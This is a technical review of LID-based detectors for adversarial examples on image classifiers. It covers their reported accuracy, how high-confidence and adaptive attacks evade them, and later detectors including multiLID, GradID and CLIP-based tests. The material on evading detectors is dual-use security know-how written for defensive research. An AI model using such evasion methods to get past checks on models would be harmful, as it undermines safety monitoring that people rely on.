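- The one-step gradient attack shifts every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error.
- An iterative version takes many smaller steps and stops as soon as the classifier is wrong.
- A longer iterative version always takes 50 steps, which usually carries the image well past that point.
- JSMA changes two pixels at a time.
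- The optimization-based attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

For comparison, they ran two scores from Feinman and colleagues. Kernel density measures how closely training examples of the predicted class surround an image in the last hidden layer. Bayesian uncertainty comes from running the network 50 times with a random part of its units switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. The AUCs, in per cent, for LID and for the two older scores combined were:

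| Data set | Detector | One-step | Iterative, stops early | Iterative, 50 steps | JSMA | Optimization-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Density and uncertainty | 82.43 | 99.20 | 98.81 | 90.12 | 95.35 |
| MNIST | LID | 96.89 | 99.60 | 99.83 | 92.24 | 99.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and uncertainty | 70.40 | 81.33 | 98.90 | 88.91 | 93.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38 | 82.51 | 99.78 | 95.87 | 98.94 |
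| SVHN | Density and uncertainty | 86.86 | 83.63 | 99.52 | 93.19 | 90.66 |
| SVHN | LID | 97.61 | 87.55 | 99.72 | 95.07 | 97.60 |

LID outperformed the older scores in all 15 comparisons. The margins range from 0.2 to 14.5 percentage points, with a median of 3.9, though Ma and colleagues describe them as large. The older scores seem to have been tested fairly, since Feinman and colleagues had themselves reported values close to those in the table, 72.23% for the one-step attack on CIFAR-10 and 81.05% for the early-stopping one.

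Perturbation size does not explain which attacks are easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, the optimization-based attack had the smallest average perturbation, with a length of 0.37, yet the detector caught it far more reliably than the one-step attack, whose perturbations were more than seven times as long. The early-stopping attack's average perturbation was also small, at 0.48, but the detector's AUC was 16 points lower than on the optimization-based attack.

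The detector also picks up attacks that fail. On MNIST, the classifier still labelled about 10% of the images correctly after the early-stopping attack, and the released code counts such images as positives. If the detector had ranked them no higher than clean and noisy images, the AUC could not have exceeded about 95%. It was 99.60%, so the detector probably responds to traces of the attack procedure and not only to misclassification.

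### Other attacks and other networks

Because an operator rarely knows which attack to expect, Ma and colleagues trained a detector on the one-step attack alone and tested it on the other four, using CIFAR-10. Its AUC was 82.30% for the early-stopping attack, 91.61% for the 50-step attack, 89.93% for JSMA and 93.32% for the optimization-based attack. Detectors trained and tested on the same attack scored 0.2 points higher for the early-stopping attack and 6 to 8 points higher for the others.

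Bayesian uncertainty transferred much worse in one case, with an AUC of 2.65% on the 50-step attack. An AUC this far below 50% means the score separates adversarial from clean images almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. The one-step attack raises the network's uncertainty above its level on clean photographs, whereas the 50-step attack pushes images so deep into the wrong class that the uncertainty falls below that level.

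Ma and colleagues conclude that the regions around different attacks have similar dimensional properties. Tests on other networks make this harder to accept. In 2018, Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, ran the LID detector on DenseNet and ResNet, two much deeper types of network. The AUCs on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training attack | Test attack | Ma and colleagues' network | DenseNet | ResNet |
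|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One-step | 82.4% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Optimization-based | Optimization-based | 98.9% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| One-step | Optimization-based | 93.3% | 71.5% | 77.5% |

The one-step attack was the hardest to detect on the small network but the easiest, or nearly the easiest, on the deep ones. The network may not be the only cause of this difference, because Lee and colleagues also trained the detector on only 10% of the test images and may have used different attack settings. On ResNet with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a detector trained on the one-step attack had an AUC of just 55.8% when tested on an iterative attack.

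Depth alone may not be the cause either. In slides for a conference talk, Ma and colleagues report that they reran the experiment on networks with batch normalization, which rescales the activations during training. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 88.55% for the one-step attack and 98.75% for the optimization-based one, so the optimization-based attack was still easier to detect, as in the original results.

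*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that reran several detectors, found that the LID detector had a high false-alarm rate on every data set except MNIST when it was trained on the optimization-based attack or on projected gradient descent, a common iterative attack. It also found that distance-based detectors do poorly on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with larger images and more classes than CIFAR-10.

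### Dimension or a learned signature?

On CIFAR-10, the separation begins only in the dense layers, where each unit combines all the outputs of the layer before, and is strongest in the final softmax layer. The estimates from the input and the 17 convolution and pooling stages may still help the logistic regression. An attack barely changes an image's distances to other images in the early layers, so the estimates there mostly reflect the picture's complexity. A high estimate at the end of the network is more suspicious in a simple picture than in a busy one, and the regression can account for this by giving the early layers negative weights. Any layer's weight can be negative, so a low estimate at some layer can count as evidence of an attack. Ma and colleagues do not report the weights. Their plots show higher final-layer estimates for images under the optimization-based attack, but a high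 AUC for the whole detector is not evidence that the estimates rise at every layer or for every attack.

The comparison with kernel density does not show whether dimension matters either. The LID detector uses one number from every layer, while each older score is a single number for the whole network, so some of the advantage may come from using more layers. A fairer comparison would put another summary of the same neighbour distances, such as their mean, through the same regression at the same layers. The released code includes a mean-distance score, but it uses only one layer and by default first projects the activations to two dimensions.

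Lee and colleagues come closer to this comparison. They replaced the LID estimates with Mahalanobis distances to the nearest class centre, taken from several layers and also combined with a logistic regression. When the training and test attacks matched, their detector, which doesn't use dimension but is otherwise similar, had a higher AUC than the LID detector in 23 of 24 cases. They also adjusted each image slightly before scoring it, so part of the gain may come from that step.

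Minibatch estimates give little information about LID itself, so the detector is better described as learning a pattern across layers in how evenly an image's neighbours are spaced. This pattern can help detect adversarial images, but it may be specific to a particular network and attack, as the reversal on deeper networks suggests.

### The authors' own adaptive test

Ma and colleagues also tried an attack that takes the detector into account. They modified the optimization-based attack to minimize

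‖x − x′‖² + α·(classification term + LID term),

where x is the clean image and x′ the attacked one. The classification term falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong class, and the LID term falls with the estimate at the layer just before the softmax. The constant α sets how much these two terms count relative to the size of the perturbation. For each image, the attack searched for the best α between 0.001 and a million.

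In tests on 1,000 images from each collection, the attack failed on every MNIST image, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images against a detector that used only that one layer. It failed on every image against the full detector. Ma and colleagues conclude that including LID in the attacker's objective does not make detection harder, whereas Carlini and Wagner had defeated kernel density detection by including kernel density in the objective.

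Failure rates this high are a reason to doubt the attack. The formula penalizes large perturbations but does not forbid them, so an attacker could replace the picture with a clean photograph of another class, which would pass the detector as often as clean photographs usually do. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list an attack that sometimes fails even without a size limit among the warning signs of a poor evaluation, because it means the search is not working properly.

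In the released code, the function that computes the LID term rescales the estimates for a whole batch so that their squares sum to one. This may have weakened the attack, because lowering every estimate by the same factor leaves the term unchanged. The published test may have used a different version of the code. The attack on the full detector also had a more basic limitation, because its objective included the estimate from only one layer, while the detector used estimates from all of them.

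Ma and colleagues say that their main goal is to characterize adversarial examples, and that a pure defence would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. They ran the attacks with default settings and left variations such as higher attack confidence to future work. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the method "was not proposed as a defense per se", but included it in their study of defences and evaded it.

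## Why the 2018 detector failed against attackers

Ma and colleagues left attack confidence to future work, and raising it was enough to defeat their detector. The optimization-based attack has a setting, κ, for how far the wrong class must lead the runner-up in the network's pre-softmax scores. In their tests κ was 0, so the wrong class only had to be ahead. The softmax turns a lead of κ into odds of e^κ to one over the runner-up. A lead of 5 therefore gives the wrong class a probability of about 99% if the remaining classes are negligible, and a lead of 10 gives odds of about 22,000 to one.

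Athalye and colleagues made high-confidence adversarial images from CIFAR-10 photographs, changing no colour value by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under four steps out of 255. They aimed the attack at the classifier alone and ignored the detector. Classifier accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the attacked images as benign, compared with 98% of clean ones, so it flagged attacks barely more often than ordinary photographs. If both percentages refer to the same images, at least 95% of the attacks fooled the classifier and also escaped detection. (The paper's summary table gives an accuracy of 5% at a limit twice as large. The two figures don't fit together, since a looser limit can only help an attacker, but either one is a defeat.)

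The detectors in this test were trained on attacks other than the ones used to test them. Ma and colleagues trained one on the optimization-based attack, and Athalye and colleagues trained another on the one-step attack. An operator's detector would also face attacks it wasn't trained on, because attackers choose their own settings.

### A search that got stuck

This result is hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' adaptive test, in which almost every attack failed. An adaptive attacker could have used the oblivious attack, so the adaptive attack they tested must have been weak.

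Athalye and colleagues attribute the problem to changes in the image's nearest neighbours during the attack. Attacks of this kind make many small changes to an image, each in the direction that improves the attacker's objective fastest. To find that direction for the LID estimate, the attack treats the current k nearest neighbours as fixed. But as the image changes, other clean images become its neighbours, and the direction that was best for the old set may be wrong for the new one.

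Four clean points on a line are enough to show this. Put them at −1.10, −1.00, 1.05 and 1.11, place the input at 0 and use k = 3:

| Input's position | Distances to the three nearest points | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.05, 1.10 | 21 |
| 0.005 | 1.005, 1.045, 1.105 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 1.00, 1.05, 1.06 | 44 |
| 1.00 | 0.05, 0.11, 2.00 | 0.5 |

At the start, the farthest of the three neighbours is the point at −1.10. Moving right increases the distance to it, which lowers the estimate. If the three neighbours stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 13 at position 0.05. But after a move of only 0.005, the point at 1.11 replaces the one at −1.10 as the third neighbour. Moving further right then raises the estimate, because the farthest neighbour gets closer. A search that follows the slope stalls at about 20, although the estimate can reach 0.5 near the two points on the right.

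The real search had far more dimensions, but Athalye and colleagues saw it fail in the expected way. When they penalized a high LID estimate, the resulting images either did not fool the classifier or still had estimates that let the detector catch them. The failure rate that Ma and colleagues reported therefore measured how hard their objective was to optimize, and was not evidence that undetectable images were rare.

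Carlini and Wagner had met this problem in 2017, when they attacked the Bayesian uncertainty detector of Feinman and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Their first objective combined the classifier and the detector in the obvious way, and the detector still caught 60% of the images, which made it look fairly robust. When they switched to an objective that was easier to optimize, 98% of the attacks succeeded.

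Nearest-neighbour methods are especially likely to give this false reassurance, because the set of neighbours changes in jumps. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) studies a defence in which an image's neighbours in each layer of a network vote on its class. The defence's designers had already tried an adaptive attack. The 2019 study replaced the sharp boundary between neighbours and non-neighbours with a gradual one, which gave the search a usable gradient, and its attack did significantly better than theirs. Sitawarin (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved on this and beat the best earlier attack on plain nearest-neighbour classifiers in less than 1% of the running time, for k above 1. Sitawarin also points out that such a search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. None of these attacks targeted the LID detector,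 but they make it unlikely that the jumps alone would have protected it for long.

### Training on confident attacks

The obvious repair is to train the detector on high-confidence images. Lu and colleagues tried this with the networks and default settings that Ma and colleagues had released. They used the optimization-based attack and the elastic-net attack, a generalization of it that also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. For each attack and each of five confidence levels, they trained one detector on exactly that combination. They then trained a second kind of detector on all five levels together. The detection rates on CIFAR-10 were:

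| Attack confidence | Optimization-based, matched training | Optimization-based, mixed training | Elastic-net, matched training | Elastic-net, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 44.6% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 43.1% | 60.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 42.7% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 43.7% | 44.3% | 44.6% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 41.7% | 41.3% | 43.1% |

Even with matched training, the most favourable case for the defender, detection of the optimization-based attack fell from 89% to 40% as confidence rose. The elastic-net attack was hard to detect even at confidence 0, though the detection rate there was 64.7% when the attack used a different rule for choosing the final image.

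Lu and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of the missed attacks. It can't explain all of them, because the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, also fell from 99.05% to 82.87%. An AUC of 83% is still well above chance, so the estimates for confident images carry some information, which a detector can use if it was trained on such images. That is probably one reason these detectors caught about 40% of confident attacks while those in Athalye and colleagues' test caught 3%, although the attacks also differed in other ways.

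Mixed training used five times as many adversarial images but made the detector worse, which surprised Lu and colleagues. Detection stayed below 45% for every attack and confidence level on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the rate for the easiest attack on CIFAR-10 fell by half. The logistic regression may be the cause, since it has a single weight for each layer. If low-confidence attacks raise the estimate at some layer and high-confidence attacks lower it or leave it unchanged, no single weight suits both. A more flexible classifier might do better, but it would still have to detect two different patterns, which would be unexpected if all adversarial images had a high LID.

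The MNIST results are less consistent. At confidence 0, Lu and colleagues measured an AUC of 89.19% for the optimization-based attack on MNIST, ten points lower than Ma and colleagues had published. On CIFAR-10, the two papers' figures differ by at most 0.2 points. The detection rate on MNIST fell from 58.6% at confidence 0 to 31.5% at confidence 30, but rose to 48.9% at confidence 40.

### Images made on another network

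Lu and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, making adversarial images on one network and testing them on the network with the detector. Detection rates were as low as 1.0%, for the optimization-based attack on CIFAR-10 at confidence 0. But the second network still classified 96.3% of those images correctly, so they were not adversarial examples for it. Failing to flag faint, harmless changes to an image is not a serious mistake, and Ma and colleagues had deliberately trained their detector to ignore harmless noise.

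What matters is how many images were both misclassified and unflagged. One can work this out from the published table, but only by reading its "post detection" classification rate as a share of all the images. As a share of the undetected ones, the columns would contradict each other. Subtracting the flagged images and the unflagged but correctly classified ones from 100% leaves the successful attacks:

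| Data set | Attack | Confidence | Misclassified | Flagged | Misclassified and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Optimization-based | 0 | 1.1% | 25.9% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | Optimization-based | 40 | 94.8% | 36.3% | 61.4% |
| MNIST | Elastic-net | 40 | 98.2% | 31.3% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimization-based | 0 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimization-based | 40 | 15.6% | 17.7% | 9.6% |
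| CIFAR-10 | Elastic-net | 40 | 30.7% | 23.4% | 19.4% |

The detector clearly failed in the high-confidence MNIST rows. Nearly every image fooled the second network, and about two-thirds escaped a detector trained on the same attack at the same confidence. The attacker needed no access to the second network or the detector. However, Lu and colleagues do not report the sizes of the perturbations. Higher confidence generally requires larger perturbations, so some of these digits may have been visibly altered.

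On CIFAR-10, most transferred images did not fool the network, even at confidence 40. The detector flagged about 37% to 38% of those that did, compared with 40% to 41% for attacks made directly on that network. High confidence had already reduced detection, and transfer seems to have reduced it only slightly further.

### Between two classes, or inside one

Experiments by Athalye and colleagues suggest that a large LID is a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of all adversarial examples. An attack that searches for the smallest possible perturbation stops just past the boundary between two classes, where there are few clean images, and this position may cause the high LID estimate.

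The softmax layer shows how this could work. In the earlier example of an image with outputs of 50% for each of two classes, the clean images of both classes were all about 0.7 away and the estimate was about 70. Suppose the attack continues until the network assigns 99% to the wrong class, and the minibatch has ten images of each class with outputs close to certainty. The ten images of the wrong class are then about 0.014 away and the next ten neighbours are about 1.4 away, so the estimate drops to about 0.4. A clean image of that class with the same outputs would get the same estimate.

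On this interpretation, confident adversarial images escape because they sit among ordinary neighbours of the wrong class. Several studies of other layers support it:

- *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which proposed the voting defence, looked at the 75 nearest training images in each layer. For adversarial inputs, the neighbours changed gradually from the correct class to the wrong one. The paper also argues that an attack is harder to detect if it ends up with many neighbours of the wrong class.
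- *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared distances in the last convolutional layer of ImageNet classifiers, and found that the great majority of adversarial images lay close to real images of the class the attacker was aiming for.
- An attack by Sabour and colleagues, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, gives an image nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a particular image of another class. The altered image still looks like the original to a person.

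Other evidence fits less well. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) counted only neighbours from the correct class and the predicted one. Adversarial images from attacks that limit the straight-line length of the perturbation or the sum of its absolute changes often had more neighbours from the correct class, even near the last hidden layer. This would be compatible with the interpretation if the attacks were low-confidence, because the images would have barely crossed the boundary.

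Ma and colleagues' own 50-step attack is a more serious difficulty. It drives images deep into the wrong class, yet the detector caught it almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, even kernel density alone, which is computed only from the predicted class, had an AUC of 98.70%. These images were evidently positioned unusually relative to the class they had entered. An attack can push an image past the ordinary members of a class, so high confidence alone doesn't make the image look normal.

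The interpretation also does not account for the network's middle layers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, found that Mahalanobis distance and the combination of kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty also did badly on attacks of mixed confidence. They suggest that previously reported differences between adversarial and normal images may hold only near the decision boundary. But they also found that the middle layers still showed signs of uncertainty when the final output was confident. Similar signs could explain why Lu and colleagues' matched detectors did better than chance at confidence 40.

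One could test this interpretation by raising the confidence of attacks on the same photographs and recording the LID estimate and the neighbours' classes at each layer. If the interpretation is right, the estimate at a layer should fall to the level of clean images of the wrong class at about the confidence where images of that class become most of the neighbours. Clean photographs that the network cannot clearly assign to one class should also have high estimates, because they too lie between classes.

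### Was it ever meant as a defence?

Ma and colleagues did not propose the detector as a defence. This fairly answers criticism of it as a finished security product, but it is a weaker answer to criticism of the paper's scientific claims. High-confidence adversarial images lack the property that the paper uses to characterize adversarial regions, so that property cannot characterize such regions in general. The paper also claims, based on its adaptive test, that the detector is robust to the optimization-based attack, and that claim has been refuted.

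The results do not refute the narrower claim that, on the networks tested, several common attacks at their default settings produce a pattern in the LID estimates that a classifier can learn.

### Other detectors with the same problem

The LID detector was not unusually weak. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined, which came from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not try to evade them. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

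Two of the cases show how a detector can pick up a real difference that has little to do with being adversarial. One method looked for unusual weight on the least important principal components, the directions in which the data hardly vary. It worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a digit are almost always exactly zero, and attacks tend to disturb them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which lacks this border. Kernel density also worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image had a higher density than its own original 80% of the time. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from regular images. Ma and colleagues proposed LID as such a property the following year, but high-confidence attacks soon ruled it out.

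High detection rates are also doubtful for a theoretical reason. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose that, for every input within distance ε of a clean image, a detector either rejects the input or lets the classifier label it correctly. If an attacker moves a clean image by at most ε/2 and the detector accepts the result, its label is correct. If the detector rejects it, the defender can search within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean original is that close. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so its label is also correct. Together, the detector, classifier and search therefore correctly classify every image that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2.

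The search could take too long to run in practice, so the proof does not yield a usable classifier. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If that is right, a claim of robust detection deserves as much suspicion as a claim of robust classification at half the distance.

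Tramèr calculated that the LID detector's published results on MNIST at a distance of 4.2 would imply a classifier with at least 99% accuracy at 2.1, where the best known classifier reached 72%. Twelve of the 14 detectors in the survey implied similar breakthroughs, which none of their designers had claimed. The calculation assumes that a detector that succeeds against a few fixed attacks will succeed against every attack of that size. Many of the original papers implicitly made the same assumption, and Tramèr identifies it as the main reason for the inflated figures.

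A fixed list of attacks is chosen before the detector exists, but a real attacker chooses afterwards and can use a different attack for each image. If two attacks each evade a detector on a different half of the images, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who has both can evade it on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack tried on it fails. Fixed lists remain common, and *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still uses LID as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with adversarial images from four standard attacks. Outscoring LID in that test is weak evidence of security, since one of the four is the optimization-based attack that defeated LID through its confidence setting.

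Attackers can also evade detectors that measure distance instead of dimension. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied images changed so much that a person can no longer recognize them, though a network still assigns them to the original class with near-total confidence. On a CIFAR-10 network, a Mahalanobis detector flagged 100% of these images at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. When the attacker added a small penalty for feature distance, detection fell to 0%, while at least 99% of the images kept their label. Detection also fell to 0% for a second detector, fitted to data the attacker had not used. A nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine distance flagged none of the images, even before the attacker took any detector into account. These images are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, so the figures do not carry over directly to the attacks on the LID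 detector.

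## Later detectors of adversarial and machine-made images

High-confidence attacks showed that not all adversarial examples have a high LID, but researchers kept working with the neighbour distances used to estimate it. Since 2022 they have computed more statistics from those distances, tried the calculation in other spaces, and applied it to images made by generative models.

### Keeping every distance

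Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, proposed a detector called multiLID. It computes the same logarithms as the standard estimator but does not average them. For each layer of the network, it keeps the whole list

−ln(r_1/r_k), −ln(r_2/r_k), …, −ln(r_k/r_k),

where r_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour. Neighbours from a minibatch can be near or far, and the authors argue that averaging mixes information from the two.

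Two made-up sets of five neighbours show what the average loses:

| Neighbours | Distances | Log ratios | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very close, the rest far | 0.28, 0.90, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.27, 0.11, 0, 0, 0 | 3.63 |
| Four in a thin shell, then a gap | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.735, 1.00 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36, 0.31, 0 | 3.63 |

The original LID detector could not distinguish these inputs at this layer. With multiLID, it is enough to check whether the first log ratio is above 1.

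However, multiLID is better described as a profile of the spacing between neighbours, because the information it adds to the average is not about dimension. Under the ideal power law, the log ratios of the k − 1 nearer neighbours are independent exponential draws with mean 1/m, where m is the dimension. Changing m rescales all the log ratios but doesn't change the distribution of their proportions to one another, so the average already contains all the information about m in the distances. Anything the full list adds must come from departures from the power law, such as one unusually close neighbour or a gap.

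Lorenz and colleagues also chose the layers more carefully, taking the last activation in each block of a deep network, and replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree splits the inputs at thresholds on individual numbers, so the forest can pick out a middle range of values, which logistic regression cannot do with a weighted sum.

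### Perfect scores on six attacks

For each attack, they trained the detector on 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images and tested it on 400, using 20 neighbours from minibatches of 100. They used deep networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attacks were the one-step and optimization-based attacks from the 2018 tests, two iterative attacks (BIM and PGD), AutoAttack, which tries four attacks in turn until one succeeds, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification.

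multiLID had an AUC of 100% for every attack and network. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged images that really are attacked, was also 100%. The original LID detector, given the same layers, had these AUCs on the main network for each collection:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 99.5% | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| BIM | 96.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
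| PGD | 99.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| AutoAttack | 96.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepFool | 94.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| Optimization-based | 91.2% | 56.3% | 62.0% |

The largest gains were on DeepFool and the optimization-based attack. Most of the improvement comes from keeping the full list. In a CIFAR-10 test that used only three layers, the LID detector had AUCs between 74% and 90%. Replacing the averages with full lists raised every AUC to at least 98.7%, even with logistic regression. Using better layers but keeping the averages gave AUCs between 93.0% and 99.8%.

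This test was easier than the 2018 one in that the negatives were all clean images, with no noisy copies. The perfect scores therefore do not show that multiLID can distinguish an attack from harmless noise of the same size.

Lorenz and colleagues thank Ma and colleagues for releasing their code, and may have kept its rule of always discarding the nearest clean image. If so, the rule may also have helped detection, because a random forest could detect a missing neighbour more easily in a full list than in an average.

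### Training on one attack and testing on another

The appendix reports what happens when the attack changes. Half the test images were attacked, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. On ImageNet, multiLID with a random forest had these accuracies:

| Trained on | One-step | PGD | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Optimization-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | – | 58.7% | 40.9% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
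| PGD | 49.6% | – | 99.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| AutoAttack | 50.0% | 95.4% | – | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepFool | 55.8% | 50.6% | 38.4% | – | 89.4% |
| Optimization-based | 55.8% | 52.6% | 35.8% | 86.4% | – |

Detectors transferred well between PGD and AutoAttack, and between DeepFool and the optimization-based attack. When a detector was trained on an attack from one pair and tested on an attack from the other, its accuracy was between 36% and 53%. PGD uses its whole perturbation allowance to increase the classifier's error, whereas DeepFool and the optimization-based attack try to change the image as little as possible, so the two kinds of attack probably leave different patterns of neighbours.

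A logistic regression detector trained on DeepFool had an AUC of 0.2% on PGD, so it ranked almost every attacked image below almost every clean one. A random forest with the same training and test attacks had an AUC of 100.0% but an accuracy of only 50.6%, because it ranked the images correctly but put nearly all of them on the same side of the threshold. A better threshold would fix this, but finding one requires examples of the new attack.

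The appendix also gives transfer results for the original LID estimates with a random forest, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of keeping the full list. Averaging over all 30 pairs of different attacks gives these accuracies for the main networks:

| Collection | LID estimates | multiLID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet | 60.9% | 61.8% |

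Using the full list produced perfect scores on known attacks but made almost no difference on unfamiliar ones, so most of what it adds seems to be specific to each attack. The choice of classifier mattered more, since multiLID with logistic regression had an accuracy of 50.0% on every CIFAR-10 pair.

Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each attack separately with constant settings, and they "do not claim to have solved the actual problem". They did not test an attacker who tries to evade multiLID.

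### The dimension of gradients

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) predict in *GradID* that attacks lower dimension, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues predicted. But they measure the dimension of gradients, not of images or activations. For each image, they compute how the network's error would change with each weight in its last layer, and treat the resulting list of numbers as a point in gradient space. They argue that adversarial images lie in narrow, steep valleys of the error, which should confine their gradients to fewer directions.

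To test one image, the detector starts with a reference set of gradients from clean images and estimates its dimension. It then adds the new image's gradient and repeats the estimate. If the new value falls outside the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile for clean images, it flags the image. The detection rates were:

| Data set | One-step | PGD | BIM | DeepFool | Optimization-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
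| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 93.9% | 95.3% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 87.6% |

The thresholds imply that the detector also flags about 20% of clean images. Razmjoo and colleagues compare their detection rates with another publication's figures for other detectors, but don't show that the false-alarm rates match.

The more serious problem is that computing the gradients requires each image's true label, which an operator would not have. Suppose p is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, e is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and h is the list of activations entering the last layer. The gradient for the layer's weights is then

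(p − e) · hᵀ.

If the network assigns 99% probability to the correct class and 1% to one other class, p − e has a length of 0.014. If it assigns 99% to a wrong class and 1% to the correct one, the length is 1.40, so for the same h the gradient is 99 times as long. But someone who knew the true label could detect the error without the gradient, by comparing the label with the network's answer.

An operator could use the predicted label instead. But then a confidently misclassified image would have about as small a gradient as a confidently classified clean one, and attackers could again benefit from making the classifier more confident in the wrong label. The published detection rates do not cover this case.

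The test on single images also does not check the prediction of lower dimension, because it flags both increases and decreases in estimated dimension. A gradient far from the reference set would be almost equally distant from all its neighbours, like the point above the sheet, and this could raise the estimate.

Labels are less of a problem in the paper's other use, where several clients train a shared model and send gradients to a server. The clients have the labels, and the server only has to estimate the dimension of each client's batch. In a simulation on SVHN with one honest client and four malicious ones, accuracy exceeded 95%. However, Razmjoo and colleagues say they focused mainly on non-adaptive attacks, and a real malicious client could adapt its gradients to avoid detection.

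### Models that combine images and text

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used LID estimates and simpler scores to detect attacks on models that match images with text. For CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, they computed LID from the 100 nearest of the 128 reference examples in a minibatch. On ImageNet, with one version of CLIP, the LID detector had AUCs of 99.3% and 99.5% on two attacks. The mean distance to the ten nearest neighbours did slightly better, at 99.7% on both.

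LID did better than mean distance when the attack targeted the combined representation of image and text. In one search task with the model ALBEF, LID's AUC was 74.3%, compared with 54.8% for mean distance. But the LID detector used several layers, including the one that combines image and text, while the distance score used only the output of the image encoder, so the higher AUC may be due to the extra layers rather than to measuring dimension.

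They also tested an attacker who penalizes a high LID estimate while altering the image. To avoid fitting the attack to one set of neighbours, they used different reference examples for the attack and for detection. Some of the LID detector's AUCs were:

| Model, image collection and attack | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer version, Flickr30k, image only | 99.4% | 31.6% |
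| CLIP, transformer version, Flickr30k, image and text | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| CLIP, convolutional version, COCO, image and text | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| ALBEF, Flickr30k, combined representation | 74.3% | 89.8% |

The top row contradicts Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that the detector remains robust, because an AUC of 31.6% means that attacked images usually looked more normal than clean ones. The higher AUC in the bottom row is not good evidence of robustness either, because it suggests that the attack searched poorly, although the adaptive test also used smaller minibatches. The mean-distance score did worse overall, with AUCs between 50% and 74% under its own adaptive attack.

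Researchers have also applied LID to text and speech. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) combines LID with curvature to detect adversarial prompts to language models. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) estimates LID at each layer of two speech models. It compares adversarial changes with harmless ones of the same strength, a control that the multiLID tests lacked. But it repeats the 2018 claim that adversarial examples have abnormally high LID without qualifying it for high-confidence attacks.

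### Detecting images from diffusion models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2023), in *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used multiLID to separate such images from photographs. Applying it directly to pixels gave poor results, so they first passed the images through an untrained ResNet18, a standard image network, with random weights. Using ten neighbours at each of eight layers gave 80 numbers per image, and a random forest learned to classify the images from these numbers.

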